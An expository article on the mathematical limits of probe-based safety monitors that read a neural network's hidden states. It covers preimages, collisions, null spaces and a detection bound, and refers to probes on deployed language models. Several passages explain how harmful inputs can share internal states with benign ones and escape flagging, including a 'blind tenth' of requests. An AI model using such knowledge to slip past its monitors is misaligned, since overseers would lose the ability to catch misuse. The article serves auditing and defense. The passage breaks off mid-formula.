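# Blind spots of safety monitors that read a neural network's internal states

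## What a monitor can and cannot tell apart

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of intermediate calculations, each of which produces a list of numbers. Some safety monitors check these numbers, rather than the user's text or the model's reply, and raise a flag when the numbers resemble those that harmful requests usually produce. This takes little extra computation because the model has to compute the numbers anyway. But no improvement to the monitor can enable it to distinguish between two inputs that produce the same numbers. It must flag both or neither, even if one is a harmless question and the other a request for help with a crime.

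Monitors of this type already guard widely used systems. The AI company Anthropic released its language model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a two-stage safeguard against use in cyberattacks, described in its *System Card* (2026). A probe, which is a small classifier that reads a network's internal numbers, screens all traffic and sends anything suspicious to a separate language model. The results from both determine whether the safeguard blocks the conversation. Anthropic kept this design for Fable 5.1. Google also runs probes on its Gemini models, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). The use of such monitors is likely to grow. Lindsey (2026) notes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, so monitors that read only outputs and written reasoning may catch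 less.

### Layers, hidden states and preimages

A network consists of layers. In the simplest design, each layer takes the list of numbers (the vector) from the layer below, multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights, adds another learned vector, and applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry. A common choice for that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$$

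The ReLU function keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A layer's output vector is called the hidden state at that layer, and many papers call the same numbers "activations". We write $h(x)$ for the hidden state that an input $x$ produces.

A layer small enough to work by hand shows how different inputs can end up with the same state. Let the input be two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and let the layer compute

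$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-4).$$

The input $(3,2)$ gives the state $(1,1)$. No other input does, because both entries are positive and the two equations can be solved for the input. The input $(2,1)$ gives $(1,0)$. The second entry is now 0, which only means that $x_1+x_2\le 4$, so every input on the half-line where $x_1-x_2=1$ and $x_1+x_2\le 4$ gives the same state. The inputs $(1,2)$ and $(0,3)$ both give $(0,0)$, as does every other point in a wedge of the plane.

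The preimage of a state is the set of inputs that the network maps to that state. In the example, the preimage is a single point for $(1,1)$, a half-line for $(1,0)$ and a wedge for $(0,0)$. The size of a preimage therefore depends on the state, even within one layer. Two different inputs in the same preimage are called a collision, and a map with no collisions is injective.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, apply these ideas to image classifiers. They note that both ReLU and subsampling, which discards part of an image network's grid of values, can make a network non-injective. They define preimages for the state at a given layer, for the logits (the raw class scores at the end) and for the final decision. Each of these sets contains the one before it. If two inputs produce the same state at a layer, they also produce the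 same values in everything the network computes from that layer alone. The restriction to that layer alone matters a great deal in a language model, though not in a simple image classifier.

Most collisions are harmless, and some are desirable. A network is invariant to a change of input if the change leaves its state or output the same, and a cat detector should be invariant to a small shift of the cat. Separating the wanted invariances from the dangerous ones requires an outside standard for what an input really is. Jacobsen and colleagues call this standard the oracle, and in practice it is usually a person's judgment. If $o(x)$ is the oracle's label for $x$, a change $\Delta x$ is a nuisance when $o(x+\Delta x)=o(x)$ and semantic when the labels differ. An auditor looks for semantic changes that leave the state the same. Two inputs that differ by such a change provide what Jacobsen and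 colleagues call an invariance-based adversarial example.

A language model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes one hidden state per token at every layer. A prompt of $T$ tokens therefore yields $T$ vectors $h_1,\dots,h_T$ at any given layer, each perhaps several thousand numbers long. To build a monitor, developers collect these vectors for many prompts that they have labeled harmful or harmless and train a probe to predict the label. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, set out the most popular version. They average the vectors over all tokens,

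$$z=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}h_t,$$

and compute the score $s=w_0+z\cdot w$, where the number $w_0$ and the vector $w$ come from training. A standard function then turns the score into a probability between 0 and 1, and a monitor raises its flag when the result passes a chosen threshold.

### A shared state means a shared score

Let $s$ be any function at all from hidden states to scores. If $h(x)=h(x')$, then

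$$s(h(x))=s(h(x')).$$

The proof is one substitution, because the two sides apply the same function to the same argument. The result holds for every $s$. Oldfield and colleagues compare linear probes with polynomial ones, which also multiply entries of the state together, and with small neural networks. All of them take the same averaged vector $z$. These probes can differ greatly in accuracy, but none of them can separate two prompts that share a $z$, and neither can any future probe that reads only $z$. Adding training data, changing the threshold, or combining many probes that read the same vector does not help. Adding random noise to the score does not help either, since the two prompts then get the same distribution of scores.

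If a monitor averages the states across tokens, it is easy to construct, on paper, two prompts that it cannot tell apart. Suppose one two-token prompt has the states $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ and another has $(1,1)$ and $(1,1)$. The prompts have no state in common, yet both average to $(1,1)$.

A monitor can also have trouble telling apart states that are nearly equal. For a linear probe, the gap between two scores is at most the length of $w$ times the distance between the two states, so nearly equal states get nearly the same score. A nonlinear probe's score can change more sharply, but it also can't separate states whose difference is lost to rounding in the computer's arithmetic.

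The limit applies only to monitors whose score depends solely on hidden states, not to classifiers that read the text itself. A two-stage design like the one on Claude Fable 5, where a separate language model contributes to the verdict, avoids the limit only in part, because that model receives only what the probe escalates. If a harmful request has the same hidden state as a benign request that the probe lets through, the probe lets the harmful one through too, and the second model never receives it.

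### From pairs of inputs to populations

A single colliding pair may never appear in real traffic, so a developer wants to know how much collisions worsen a monitor's performance across all the requests it will receive. The same reasoning extends to that question.

Let $P(a)$ be the probability that a harmful input reaches the state $a$, and $Q(a)$ the probability that a benign input reaches it. A monitor amounts to a set $A$ of states that it flags. Its detection rate is $P(A)$, the share of harmful inputs whose states fall in $A$, and its false-alarm rate is $Q(A)$. Then

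$$P(A)-Q(A)=\sum_{a\in A}\bigl(P(a)-Q(a)\bigr)\;\le\sum_{a:\,P(a)>Q(a)}\bigl(P(a)-Q(a)\bigr).$$

The inequality holds because the right-hand side keeps every positive term and drops every negative one, so no choice of $A$ can give a larger sum. The sum on the right is the total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. For states that vary continuously, integrals replace the sums. The bound also covers a monitor that flags state $a$ with probability $\varphi(a)$, because this multiplies each term by a number between 0 and 1. The detection rate minus the false-alarm rate therefore cannot exceed the total variation distance between the distributions of harmful and benign states.

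Suppose that 90% of harmful inputs reach states that benign inputs never reach, while the other 10% spread over states exactly as benign inputs do. The total variation distance is then 0.9. Suppose also that the developer tolerates a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best possible monitor flags every state that only harmful inputs reach, which catches 90% of the harmful inputs and costs no false alarms. It has a budget of 1% left, and can spend it only on states where the two populations are mixed in fixed proportion. Flagging 1% of the benign inputs there also catches 1% of the remaining tenth, or 0.1% of all harmful inputs. The total comes to 90.1%. (The bound by itself would have allowed 91%. It is exact here only at a false-alarm rate of zero.)

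A monitor can flag 90.1% of harmful requests and only 1% of benign ones, yet be unable to tell a tenth of the harmful requests from benign ones. The 90.1% is an average over the harmful requests in the test, and it holds only while harmful users keep to the same mix. Someone who sends only requests from the blind tenth gets flagged 1% of the time, as often as an innocent user. If the monitor uses no randomness, even that 1% is an average, because the monitor always flags a few of those requests and never flags the rest. Loosening the threshold helps little. Accepting a false-alarm rate of 10% would raise the overall detection rate to just 91%, and the monitor would catch only 10% of requests from the blind tenth.

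The inequality can also be used to infer from a measured detection rate how much harmful and benign internal states must differ. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, had Claude Fable 5 assess the safety of its own conversations right after each reply. At a 1% false-positive rate, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as potentially harmful. If we treat the stronger classifier's labels as correct and ignore sampling error, the total variation distance between harmful and benign conversations, in the internal states from which the model computes its assessment, must be at least 0.77. For high-priority conversations, 94% of which were flagged, it must be at least 0.93. The misses don't show that harmful and benign states overlap. The states of the missed conversations might coincide with benign ones,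 or they might differ clearly and the assessment might have been wrong.

Any set of internal states corresponds to the set of inputs that produce it, so the distance between two populations of states can never exceed the distance between the two populations of inputs. Sometimes the inputs themselves are hard to tell apart. A security tester and an intruder can type the same request word for word, and then a monitor that reads the full text fails along with one that reads the states. Hidden states account only for the amount by which the distance between states falls short of the distance between inputs.

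### What the last token's state leaves out

So far, we have not specified what "the state" is. In a language model, the term can refer to many different things that a monitor can read, and what a collision means depends on which of them it reads.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which token positions pass information through attention. At each layer, each position computes a set of weights over itself and all earlier positions. It then takes a weighted sum of vectors computed from those positions' states and adds it to its own state. Information therefore flows only from earlier positions to later ones. After the top layer, the model converts the last position's state into probabilities for the next token, draws a token, appends it to the text, and computes states for the new position in the same way.

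Because information flows towards the end of the text, the last token's state at a given layer summarizes the prompt, and a developer might well train a probe on it alone. But the model keeps using the earlier positions after it has computed that state. The last position attends to them again at the next layer, and when the model produces a new token, that token's position attends to them at every layer. Software stores the vectors that attention needs from earlier positions in a KV cache (for "keys" and "values"), so that the model need not recompute them. The self-assessment that Zhang and colleagues describe takes little compute because the finished conversation is already in the cache, and the few tokens of the assessment can attend to it there.

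Suppose two two-token prompts differ only in their first token. The first position's state is $(1,1)$ in one prompt and $(1,-1)$ in the other, and attention at the first layer depends on, and passes on, only the first coordinate. The last position then receives the same information in both prompts and ends the layer in the same state. A monitor that reads only that state has a collision, even though the first position's states still differ. If attention at the second layer passes on the second coordinate, the last position receives $1$ in one prompt and $-1$ in the other. Its states now differ, and the model can give quite different replies.

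This is why the nesting of preimages in an image classifier does not carry over to single token positions. In the example, a later layer separates two inputs that an earlier layer had merged. This is possible only because the later state depends on the neighboring state as well as the earlier one.

A complete reading covers every hidden state on which the rest of the computation depends. A partial reading covers only some of them, such as one position or an average over positions. Whether a reading is complete depends on how much of "the rest" one cares about:

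- The last position's state after the top layer fixes the probabilities of the next token, and is complete for that purpose. It is partial for the remainder of the reply, since the tokens after that will attend to the earlier positions.
- The states of all positions at one middle layer also fix the probabilities of the next token, because the layers above have nothing else to work from. They do not by themselves fix the whole reply. A new token starts at the bottom of the network, and on its way up it attends to vectors from the layers below the one the monitor reads.
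- For the whole reply, a complete reading has to include the cached keys and values at every layer, or states that determine them, together with the final state that produces the first new token.

Few probes come close to the last of these. An average over positions, such as the vector $z$, is not complete for any of the listed purposes.

### A collision or a poor probe

A monitor can give a harmful input and a benign one the same score in three situations. People who discuss the weaknesses of probes easily confuse these situations.

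When two inputs collide under a complete reading, everything the model computes afterward is the same for both, so the model cannot tell them apart either. Each possible reply has the same probability for both inputs. If the model refuses one request and fulfills the other, the difference comes from random token sampling, not from anything in the requests.

A collision under a partial reading does not support that conclusion. The two inputs produce the same internal state where the monitor reads but may produce different states elsewhere, as in the example of the two-token prompts, so the model may help with one request in detail and treat the other as small talk. This case is more troubling for safety, because the model can act on a difference that the monitor cannot detect. It is also easier to fix, because a wider reading could include the missing information.

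In the remaining case, the states differ, but the probe gives them the same score. A linear probe's score changes only when the state moves along the direction $w$, so if $w\cdot(h-h')=0$, the states $h$ and $h'$ get the same score however far apart they are. If the state has 4,096 numbers, 4,095 independent directions have no effect on the score. A better probe on the same states can help here. On some language models, the polynomial probes that Oldfield and colleagues trained were up to 10% more accurate than linear probes at classifying particular categories of harmful prompts. Both types of probe took the same averaged vector as input, so the vector must have held information that the linear probes did not use.

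Error rates seldom show whether a network represents two inputs with the same internal state or the monitor misses a difference between their states. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that linear probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of the benign but harmful-sounding prompts in an independent set. The paper did not test whether any benign and harmful prompts, such as a question about "killing" a computer process and one about killing a person, produced the same state. On the same set, the probes also lost much of their earlier advantage over using the prompt's words alone, which would fit a probe that relies on vocabulary while the rest of the state carries the intent. Most of the false alarms seem likelier to come from the probes than from identical states, but only a comparison of the states could establish this.

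When a monitor gives similar scores to two inputs that an oracle labels differently, an auditor first compares the exact vectors that enter the probe. If they differ by more than rounding error, the probe is at fault. If they are equal, the auditor then compares the states that the monitor does not read. If those differ, the monitor misses the difference between the inputs because it reads only some of the states. If all the states on which the later computation depends agree, no monitor inside the network can distinguish the inputs, so a check on the input itself is needed.

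### What an auditor must settle first

Before searching for collisions, an auditor has to know which distinction the monitor is meant to draw. It may concern the input, such as whether a user is asking for help with an attack, or the output, such as whether the reply contains working attack code. Published monitors differ on this. Kramár and colleagues studied monitoring prompts only. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to detect harmful content in a model's replies as the model writes them, using labels that apply to the whole exchange. Its method inspired the safeguard on Claude Fable 5.

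Which collisions matter depends on whether the monitor is meant to detect a fact about the output or about the input. If the fact is about the output and the reading is complete, two colliding prompts have the same chance of drawing a harmful reply, so there is no difference between them for the monitor to miss. If chance leads to two different replies, the new tokens produce new states, and a monitor that keeps reading during the reply can pick those up. For facts about the output, then, the collisions to worry about are those under partial readings. For facts about the input, collisions under complete readings matter too. If an image model maps a scan with a tumor and a scan without one to the same state, it will call both healthy or both diseased. One of those answers is wrong, but a monitor on the model's hidden states cannot tell which, because it cannot distinguish the two scans.

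The auditor also has to know exactly which states the monitor reads, because a monitor that reads different states may be able to tell apart two inputs that this one cannot. "A probe on the model's activations" is too vague a description. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) used only the final layer of the language model LLaMA-3.1-8B. Its probes did well on standard tests, with F1 scores (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 99%, 83% and 84% on three collections of harmful and harmless text, but the paper acknowledges that earlier layers may encode safety differently. Cunningham and colleagues compute a score at every token position, from one layer or from several layers joined end to end. During training, they average the scores over a sliding window of neighboring tokens so that one odd token cannot cause a whole text to be flagged as harmful.

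The order of operations inside the monitor matters when the probe is nonlinear. A linear probe gives the same result whether the software averages the states and then scores the average, or scores each state and then averages the scores. In the earlier example, one prompt has states $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ and the other has $(1,1)$ twice. A monitor that averages first gets $(1,1)$ for both, so it cannot tell them apart. A monitor that first computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1-1)$ at each position, where $h_1$ is now the first entry of that position's state, gets $1$ and $0$ for the first prompt and $0$ and $0$ for the second. The averages are ½ and 0, so this monitor can tell the prompts apart.

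## Measure the invariant directions around one input

An auditor who knows which hidden states a monitor reads can look for other inputs that produce the same states. Finding them among all possible inputs is hard for a deep network, but finding them close to one input takes only linear algebra. For a single ReLU layer, the auditor can write down the whole preimage exactly.

### A network as one matrix

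A ReLU neuron is active when the weighted sum it receives is positive, and inactive otherwise. Take an input $x$ and list which neurons are active, up to the layer the monitor reads. The inputs that give the same list form a linear region, a flat-sided piece of input space. No neuron switches inside it, so each ReLU there only multiplies by one or by zero, and the network reduces to fixed matrices and fixed added vectors. Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks*, write the resulting map on a region $P$ as $A_Px+b_P$. For a state read after the ReLU of layer $L$,

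$$h(x)=A_Px+b_P,\qquad A_P=D^LA^L\,D^{L-1}A^{L-1}\cdots D^1A^1.$$

Here $A^l$ is the weight matrix of layer $l$, and $D^l$ is a diagonal matrix with a one for each active neuron and a zero for each inactive one. Multiplying by $D^l$ sets the rows of the inactive neurons to zero. The vector $b_P$ is the total contribution of the biases.

If $x$ and $x+v$ both lie in $P$, subtraction gives $h(x+v)-h(x)=A_Pv$. The state therefore stays the same exactly when $A_Pv=0$. The solutions $v$ make up the null space of $A_P$, and its dimension is the number of input values minus the rank of the matrix. The rank cannot exceed the number of entries in the state. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has $3\times224\times224=150{,}528$ values, so a layer of 2,048 numbers leaves at least

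$$150{,}528-2{,}048=148{,}480$$

independent directions in which the image can change, within the region, without any effect on the state. That is 98.6% of all directions, as Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Is Local Enough?*, note for ResNet-50, a widely used image network whose final state has this size.

$A_P$ is the Jacobian of the state, the table of derivatives of every state entry with respect to every input value. In practice, standard training software computes it with one backward pass per state entry instead of multiplying out the chain of matrices. For ResNet-50 the table takes about 1.2 gigabytes. Szymkowiak and colleagues then computed the eigenvalues of the much smaller matrix $A_PA_P^{\mathsf T}$ and treated any eigenvalue below a millionth of the largest as zero. The computation took roughly one to six seconds per image on a single high-end graphics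 processor, depending on the network.

The count of 148,480 is a minimum. For 836 of the 1,000 photographs tested, ResNet-50's 1,024th-largest eigenvalue was zero by that standard, so the state responded to fewer than half as many directions as its width allows.

An auditor should differentiate the network's internal state with respect to the input, rather than the monitor's score. The score is a single number, so almost all independent input directions leave it unchanged to first order, including many that a better probe could detect.

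The size of the null space also doesn't show whether any of these directions matters to an oracle. A direction picked at random from 148,480 dimensions looks like faint static, but some combination of them might still turn one object into another.

### How far a null direction stays null

All of this holds inside one region, and regions can be very small. Szymkowiak and colleagues measured how small in seven trained image networks. They measured distance in gray levels, where one gray level is a typical change of one step per pixel value on the usual scale from 0 to 255. For each image, they drew 64 random directions from the null space, moved the image along each direction and its opposite, and recorded how much the state actually changed. In most images, by around one gray level, moving along these supposedly invariant directions changed the state as much as the Jacobian predicts for an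 ordinary random direction.

For ordinary random directions, the linear prediction was off by more than 10% at even smaller changes, with a median of 0.05 to 0.31 gray levels depending on the network. Rounding an image to whole pixel values introduces an error of about 0.29 gray levels, so the linear map often fails for changes too small for an ordinary image file to record. Only some of these networks use ReLU throughout. The others contain smooth functions and have no linear regions, so their null space is exact only in the limit of tiny changes.

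Preimages can extend further than one gray level, because the measurement followed straight lines and a preimage can curve. *A Nonlinear Singular Value Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) gives the usual geometric picture, in which the null space of a nonlinear map "bends" into a curved surface. In a ReLU network, the bending happens at the borders between regions. The next region has its own matrix, with at least 148,480 null dimensions by the same count, and the two maps agree along the border, so the preimage typically continues at a slightly different angle. The null space at $x$ gives only the preimage's initial directions, and following it further requires recomputing the matrix in each new region.

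### The exact preimage of a single layer

For one ReLU layer, the auditor can avoid the problem of small regions altogether. Suppose the layer computes $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(Ax+b)$, and write $a_i$ for the $i$-th row of $A$. As in the earlier two-neuron example, an active neuron reveals its weighted sum exactly, and an inactive one only that the sum was not positive. An input $x$ therefore produces the state $y$ if and only if

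$$a_i\cdot x+b_i=y_i\ \text{ where } y_i>0,\qquad a_i\cdot x+b_i\le 0\ \text{ where } y_i=0.$$

The equalities define a flat subspace, and each inequality removes everything on one side of a plane. *Geometry of Deep Convolutional Networks* (Carlsson, 2019) describes preimages this way and adds the requirement $x\ge0$, because the input to a later layer is the output of an earlier ReLU. An auditor examining the first layer would instead require every pixel to lie between 0 and 1.

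Consider a layer with three inputs and four neurons:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2+x_3),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_3-3),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1-x_3-1).$$

At the input $(1,1,1)$ the four sums are $2$, $2$, $-1$ and $-3$, so the state is $(2,2,0,0)$. The two active neurons give the equations $x_1+x_2=2$ and $x_2+x_3=2$, so $x_1=x_3$ and every solution has the form $(t,\,2-t,\,t)$. The third and fourth neurons stay at zero when $2t-3\le0$ and $-2t-1\le0$, which means $-0.5\le t\le1.5$. The preimage is the line segment from $(-0.5,\,2.5,\,-0.5)$ to $(1.5,\,0.5,\,1.5)$.

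A monitor of this layer can determine that $x_1 = x_3$ and $x_1 + x_2 = 2$, but not whether $x_1$ is positive, because the segment contains points where it is and points where it isn't. If the sign of $x_1$ separates harmful inputs from harmless ones, no probe on these four numbers will classify this state reliably. Counting dimensions alone would not have revealed the problem, because the layer has more neurons than input coordinates.

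### Point, bounded or unbounded

Preimages of a ReLU layer come in three kinds, and Behrmann and colleagues give conditions for each.

If the rows of the active neurons have rank $n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs, the equations have only one solution, so the preimage is a single point. In the example, the input $(3,1,3)$ activates the first three neurons, whose rows are independent, so no other input shares its state. The inequalities can also reduce the preimage to a point, but only if several planes meet in exactly the right place. Behrmann and colleagues consider this very unlikely unless someone designs the layer for it.

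If the active rows have a lower rank, the preimage may extend forever. It does so when some nonzero direction $v$ satisfies

$$a_i\cdot v=0\ \text{ for active neurons},\qquad a_i\cdot v\le0\ \text{ for inactive ones}.$$

Moving along such a $v$ keeps every active sum fixed and never raises an inactive one, so $x+cv$ gives the same state for every positive $c$. If no such direction exists, the preimage is a bounded polytope, like the segment above.

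A linear program, which is a standard and fast type of optimization problem, decides between these two cases. Let $k$ be the dimension of the null space of the active rows. The auditor projects each inactive row onto that null space, which gives vectors $\bar a_i$ with $k$ entries each, and asks the solver for weights $\alpha_i$ such that

$$\alpha_i\ge0,\qquad \sum_i\alpha_i=1,\qquad \sum_i\alpha_i\bar a_i=0.$$

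If no such weights exist, all the projected rows point to one side of some plane, and the preimage is unbounded on the other side. If they do exist, the rows surround the origin, and moving far enough in any direction violates an inequality. This test assumes that the origin doesn't lie on the edge of the set the rows span. Requiring strictly positive weights and checking that the projected rows have rank $k$ removes the assumption. The auditor can skip the program when there are $k$ or fewer inactive neurons, because so few rows cannot surround the origin.

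In the example, the null space of the active rows is the line along $(1,-1,1)$. The inactive rows project onto it as $2/\sqrt3$ and $-2/\sqrt3$, which cancel with weights of ½ each, so the preimage is bounded. Without the fourth neuron, only one inactive row would remain, and the preimage would be the half-line $t\le1.5$.

If a layer has as many neurons as inputs and an invertible weight matrix, the preimage of any state it produces is either a single point or unbounded. Vallin, Larsson and Larson (2023) analyze this case in *The Geometric Structure of Fully-Connected ReLU Layers* by using the neurons' weighted sums as coordinates. In these coordinates, the state determines each positive sum, but the sum of an inactive neuron can be zero or any negative number. Ten inactive neurons therefore give a ten-dimensional unbounded preimage, and the layer fully preserves an input only if none of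 its sums is negative.

A linear program can find the largest and smallest values that any chosen weighted sum of the inputs takes on the preimage. In the example, $x_1$ ranges from $-0.5$ to $1.5$. Because these ranges can be found directly, an auditor seldom needs to compute the whole preimage, which Carlsson warns takes time exponential in the number of inputs for a fully connected layer. For images, the range is more useful than knowing whether the preimage is bounded, since limits on pixel values make every preimage bounded. These tests cover one input at a time. *Convex Geometry of ReLU-Layers, Injectivity on the Ball and Local Reconstruction* (2023) offers a computable check that a layer is injective on a whole ball of inputs.

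### Three digits with the same features

Behrmann and colleagues applied the system of equalities and inequalities to a network trained on MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. The first layer had 100 ReLU neurons, so every preimage had at least 684 dimensions inside its region. They searched the test images for those that activated the fewest neurons. Starting from one of these, a "3", they used a linear program to search its preimage for the image with pixel values between 0 and 1 that best matched a digit of another class.

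The program turned the "3" into one image that looks like a "6" and another that looks like a "4". All three produce identical values in all 100 neurons, so the network must assign them the same class. The two new images are therefore invariance-based adversarial examples in the strict sense. They show that the invariant directions of a trained network can contain a change of meaning, which the dimension count left open. They don't establish how often this happens, because the starting images were the most favorable in the test set and the layer was narrow, with about one neuron for every eight pixels.

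In a second experiment, Behrmann and colleagues used a much wider first layer of 3,500 neurons, so that a typical image would activate about 784 of them. Images that activated 784 or more had single-point preimages, assuming the active rows had full rank. Between 723 and 784 active neurons, some preimages were bounded and others unbounded. Below 723, all were unbounded, although at least 2,778 inactive neurons each contributed an inequality. Evidently, even thousands of inequalities can leave a preimage unbounded if their rows don't point in all directions.

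Behrmann and colleagues also made a preliminary check of whether bounded preimages allow the same kind of manipulation. They found bounded preimages only where the active neurons determined the image so closely that the remaining changes were imperceptible. For this network, then, the number of active neurons was a good first indicator of risk, and it takes almost no work to record.

### Invariance in the first step of a vision transformer

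Some modern image models have invariant directions that are the same for every input. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and multiplies the pixel values of each patch by one learned matrix to get a vector called the patch embedding. This step has no ReLU, so anything in the null space of the matrix disappears whatever the image shows, and later layers can't recover it. *Approximate Nullspace Augmented Finetuning for Robust Vision Transformers* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2024) measured these null spaces in eight pretrained models. The table compares the results with the minimum that follows from counting dimensions.

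| Model and patch size | Values per patch | Embedding length | Minimum null space | Measured null space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-tiny, 16×16 | 768 | 192 | 576 | 576 |
| ViT-small, 32×32 | 3,072 | 384 | 2,688 | 2,688 |
| ViT-small, 16×16 | 768 | 384 | 384 | 384 |
| ViT-base, 32×32 | 3,072 | 768 | 2,304 | 2,304 |
| ViT-base, 16×16 | 768 | 768 | 0 | 2 |
| ViT-base, 8×8 | 192 | 768 | 0 | 0 |
| ViT-large, 32×32 | 3,072 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
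| ViT-large, 16×16 | 768 | 1,024 | 0 | 0 |

Seven of the eight models lose the minimum possible number of dimensions. Training made the eighth, ViT-base with 16×16 patches, lose only two more. Patch size has the largest effect on the number lost. A 224×224 image contains 49 patches of 32×32 pixels, and each can change independently, so ViT-base with 32×32 patches discards $49\times2{,}304=112{,}896$ dimensions, or three quarters of the image's total. With 8×8 patches, ViT-base discards none at this step.

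Liu and colleagues illustrate the effect by adding visible noise to an image without changing the model's predictions at all. The object is still recognizable, so the noise is irrelevant to the task and the invariance does no harm in this case. If such an image were saved to an ordinary file, the predictions would no longer match exactly, because rounding the pixels adds a small error outside the null space.

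The layers after the patch embedding are nonlinear, so Liu and colleagues could only approximate a null space for them. They used gradient descent to find a single noise vector that, when added to the embeddings of any image, barely changed the model's predictions on average. Shuffling the vector's entries, which preserves its length but changes its direction, made the predictions much worse, so the layers tolerate noise only in particular directions. Because this result is averaged over a data set, it is weaker evidence about any one hidden state than the exact null spaces are.

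### Directions that are nearly invariant

Many input directions change the state only slightly. The singular value decomposition of the Jacobian ranks directions by how much they change it. It gives a set of perpendicular input directions $v_1,v_2,\dots$, each with a singular value $\sigma_i\ge0$, such that a small step of length $\varepsilon$ along $v_i$ moves the state by $\varepsilon\sigma_i$. A singular value of zero means exact invariance. If a monitor cannot detect differences smaller than $\tau$, it misses any step along $v_i$ shorter than $\tau/\sigma_i$, provided the linear map still holds over that distance. With $\tau=0.01$ and $\sigma_i=0.001$, the input could move up to 10 units along $v_i$ undetected.

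Trained networks tend to have a few large singular values and many small ones. *Intriguing Differences Between Zero-Shot and Systematic Evaluations of Vision-Language Transformer Models* (Salman, Shams and colleagues, 2024) found several dominant directions in ImageBind, a model that represents images and text in a shared space of 1,024 numbers. *Neural Expansion* (2026) reports that only 10 to 15 singular values were significantly above zero in a network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small color images made up of 3,072 numbers each.

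Training seems to increase this imbalance. In an MNIST network, *Neural Expansion* measured how far an image can move in each direction before the predicted class changes. Between the first and the fiftieth pass through the training data, the average distance grew from about 7 to 11.5, where 1 is the largest distance within the input space. It grew along directions with small singular values and shrank along those with large ones. This trend is more informative than the distances themselves, which mean little for a monitor because lines that long mostly run through points that aren't valid images, and because an unchanged class is a weaker condition than an unchanged state.

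A small singular value can also overstate the invariance. In the networks that Szymkowiak and colleagues tested, the state moved farther along weak directions than the Jacobian predicted. For the 1,024th direction of ResNet-50, in the images where it was not null, the squared distance peaked at 74 times the prediction, so the state moved more than eight times as far as predicted. Along the strongest direction the state moved less than predicted, and at about one gray level the squared distance was at most 3.2% of the prediction. Singular values therefore exaggerate the contrast between sensitive and insensitive directions. They are a good way to choose which directions to test, but the auditor then has to apply a change of realistic size and compare the two states directly.

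Similar caution applies to language models. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) constructs, for a given prompt, a matrix that reproduces the model's computation on the token embeddings. It finds that a few singular directions account for nearly all of this computation in models of up to 70 billion parameters. The construction holds parts of the network, such as the attention weights, at the values they take for that prompt. A different prompt would change those values too, so a small singular value doesn't establish that changing the embeddings in that direction would leave the model's internal state unchanged. A user also can't move an embedding in an arbitrary direction, since each token has one fixed vector.

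Replacing ReLU with another activation function can turn exact invariance into near-invariance. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative sums by a small number, such as 0.01, and ELU bends them smoothly toward a negative limit. Both are injective, but Behrmann and colleagues point out that they only replace invariance with an unstable inverse, in which tiny differences between states correspond to large differences between inputs. With leaky ReLU in the four-neuron layer, the two ends of the segment have the states $(2,2,-0.04,0)$ and $(2,2,0,-0.04)$. These states differ, so a sufficiently precise monitor could determine the sign of $x_1$. But the inputs are 3.46 apart and their states are only 0.057 apart, so noise of that size in the state would hide the difference.

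Behrmann and colleagues also found the opposite trade in a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. At one layer, the number of nonzero singular values dropped and the smallest ones disappeared, so the layer had more exactly invariant directions than the one before it, but what it retained was easier to recover. They also cite a reversible network, trained on a large collection of photographs, that has no exact invariance before its last layer but whose inverse is strongly unstable. Changing the activation function does not affect the dimension count. A leaky ReLU layer of 2,048 numbers still leaves at least 148,480 null directions around every 224 by 224 image.

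## Estimate the preimage over the whole input space

The matrix at one input describes the preimage only inside that input's linear region. Other inputs with the same state can lie far away, and derivatives at the first input don't reveal them. For example, a network with one input that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)=|x|$ has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, so the local test finds no invariant direction, yet 3 and −3 both produce the state 3. To find such cases, an auditor has to combine the pieces of the preimage from all regions.

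### One slice per region

In each linear region $P$ the network computes $A_Px+b_P$, so the inputs there that produce a given state $a$ are

$$\{x\in P:\ A_Px=a-b_P\}.$$

This is a flat slice through the region. It is a polytope if the inputs have limits, as pixel values do, and otherwise it may extend without limit. The full preimage is the union of these slices, at most one per region. Forets and Schilling (2023) point out in *The inverse problem for neural networks* that researchers knew the essentials of this result long before ReLU became common. Many regions contribute nothing, because the equation has no solution there or its solutions fall outside $P$. If $A_P$ has full column rank (its rank equals the number of inputs), the equation has at most one solution, so the region adds at most one point.

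Researchers often use the number of regions to measure a network's complexity, but small examples show that this number doesn't measure how finely the network distinguishes inputs. The map $x_1+x_2$ has one region, and each of its preimages is a whole line. A layer that outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$ for each of $n$ inputs has $2^n$ regions, and each preimage is a single point, because subtracting the second output from the first gives back $x_i$.

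Sometimes the count does match the size of the preimage. On the interval from 0 to 1, the function

$$T(x)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12)$$

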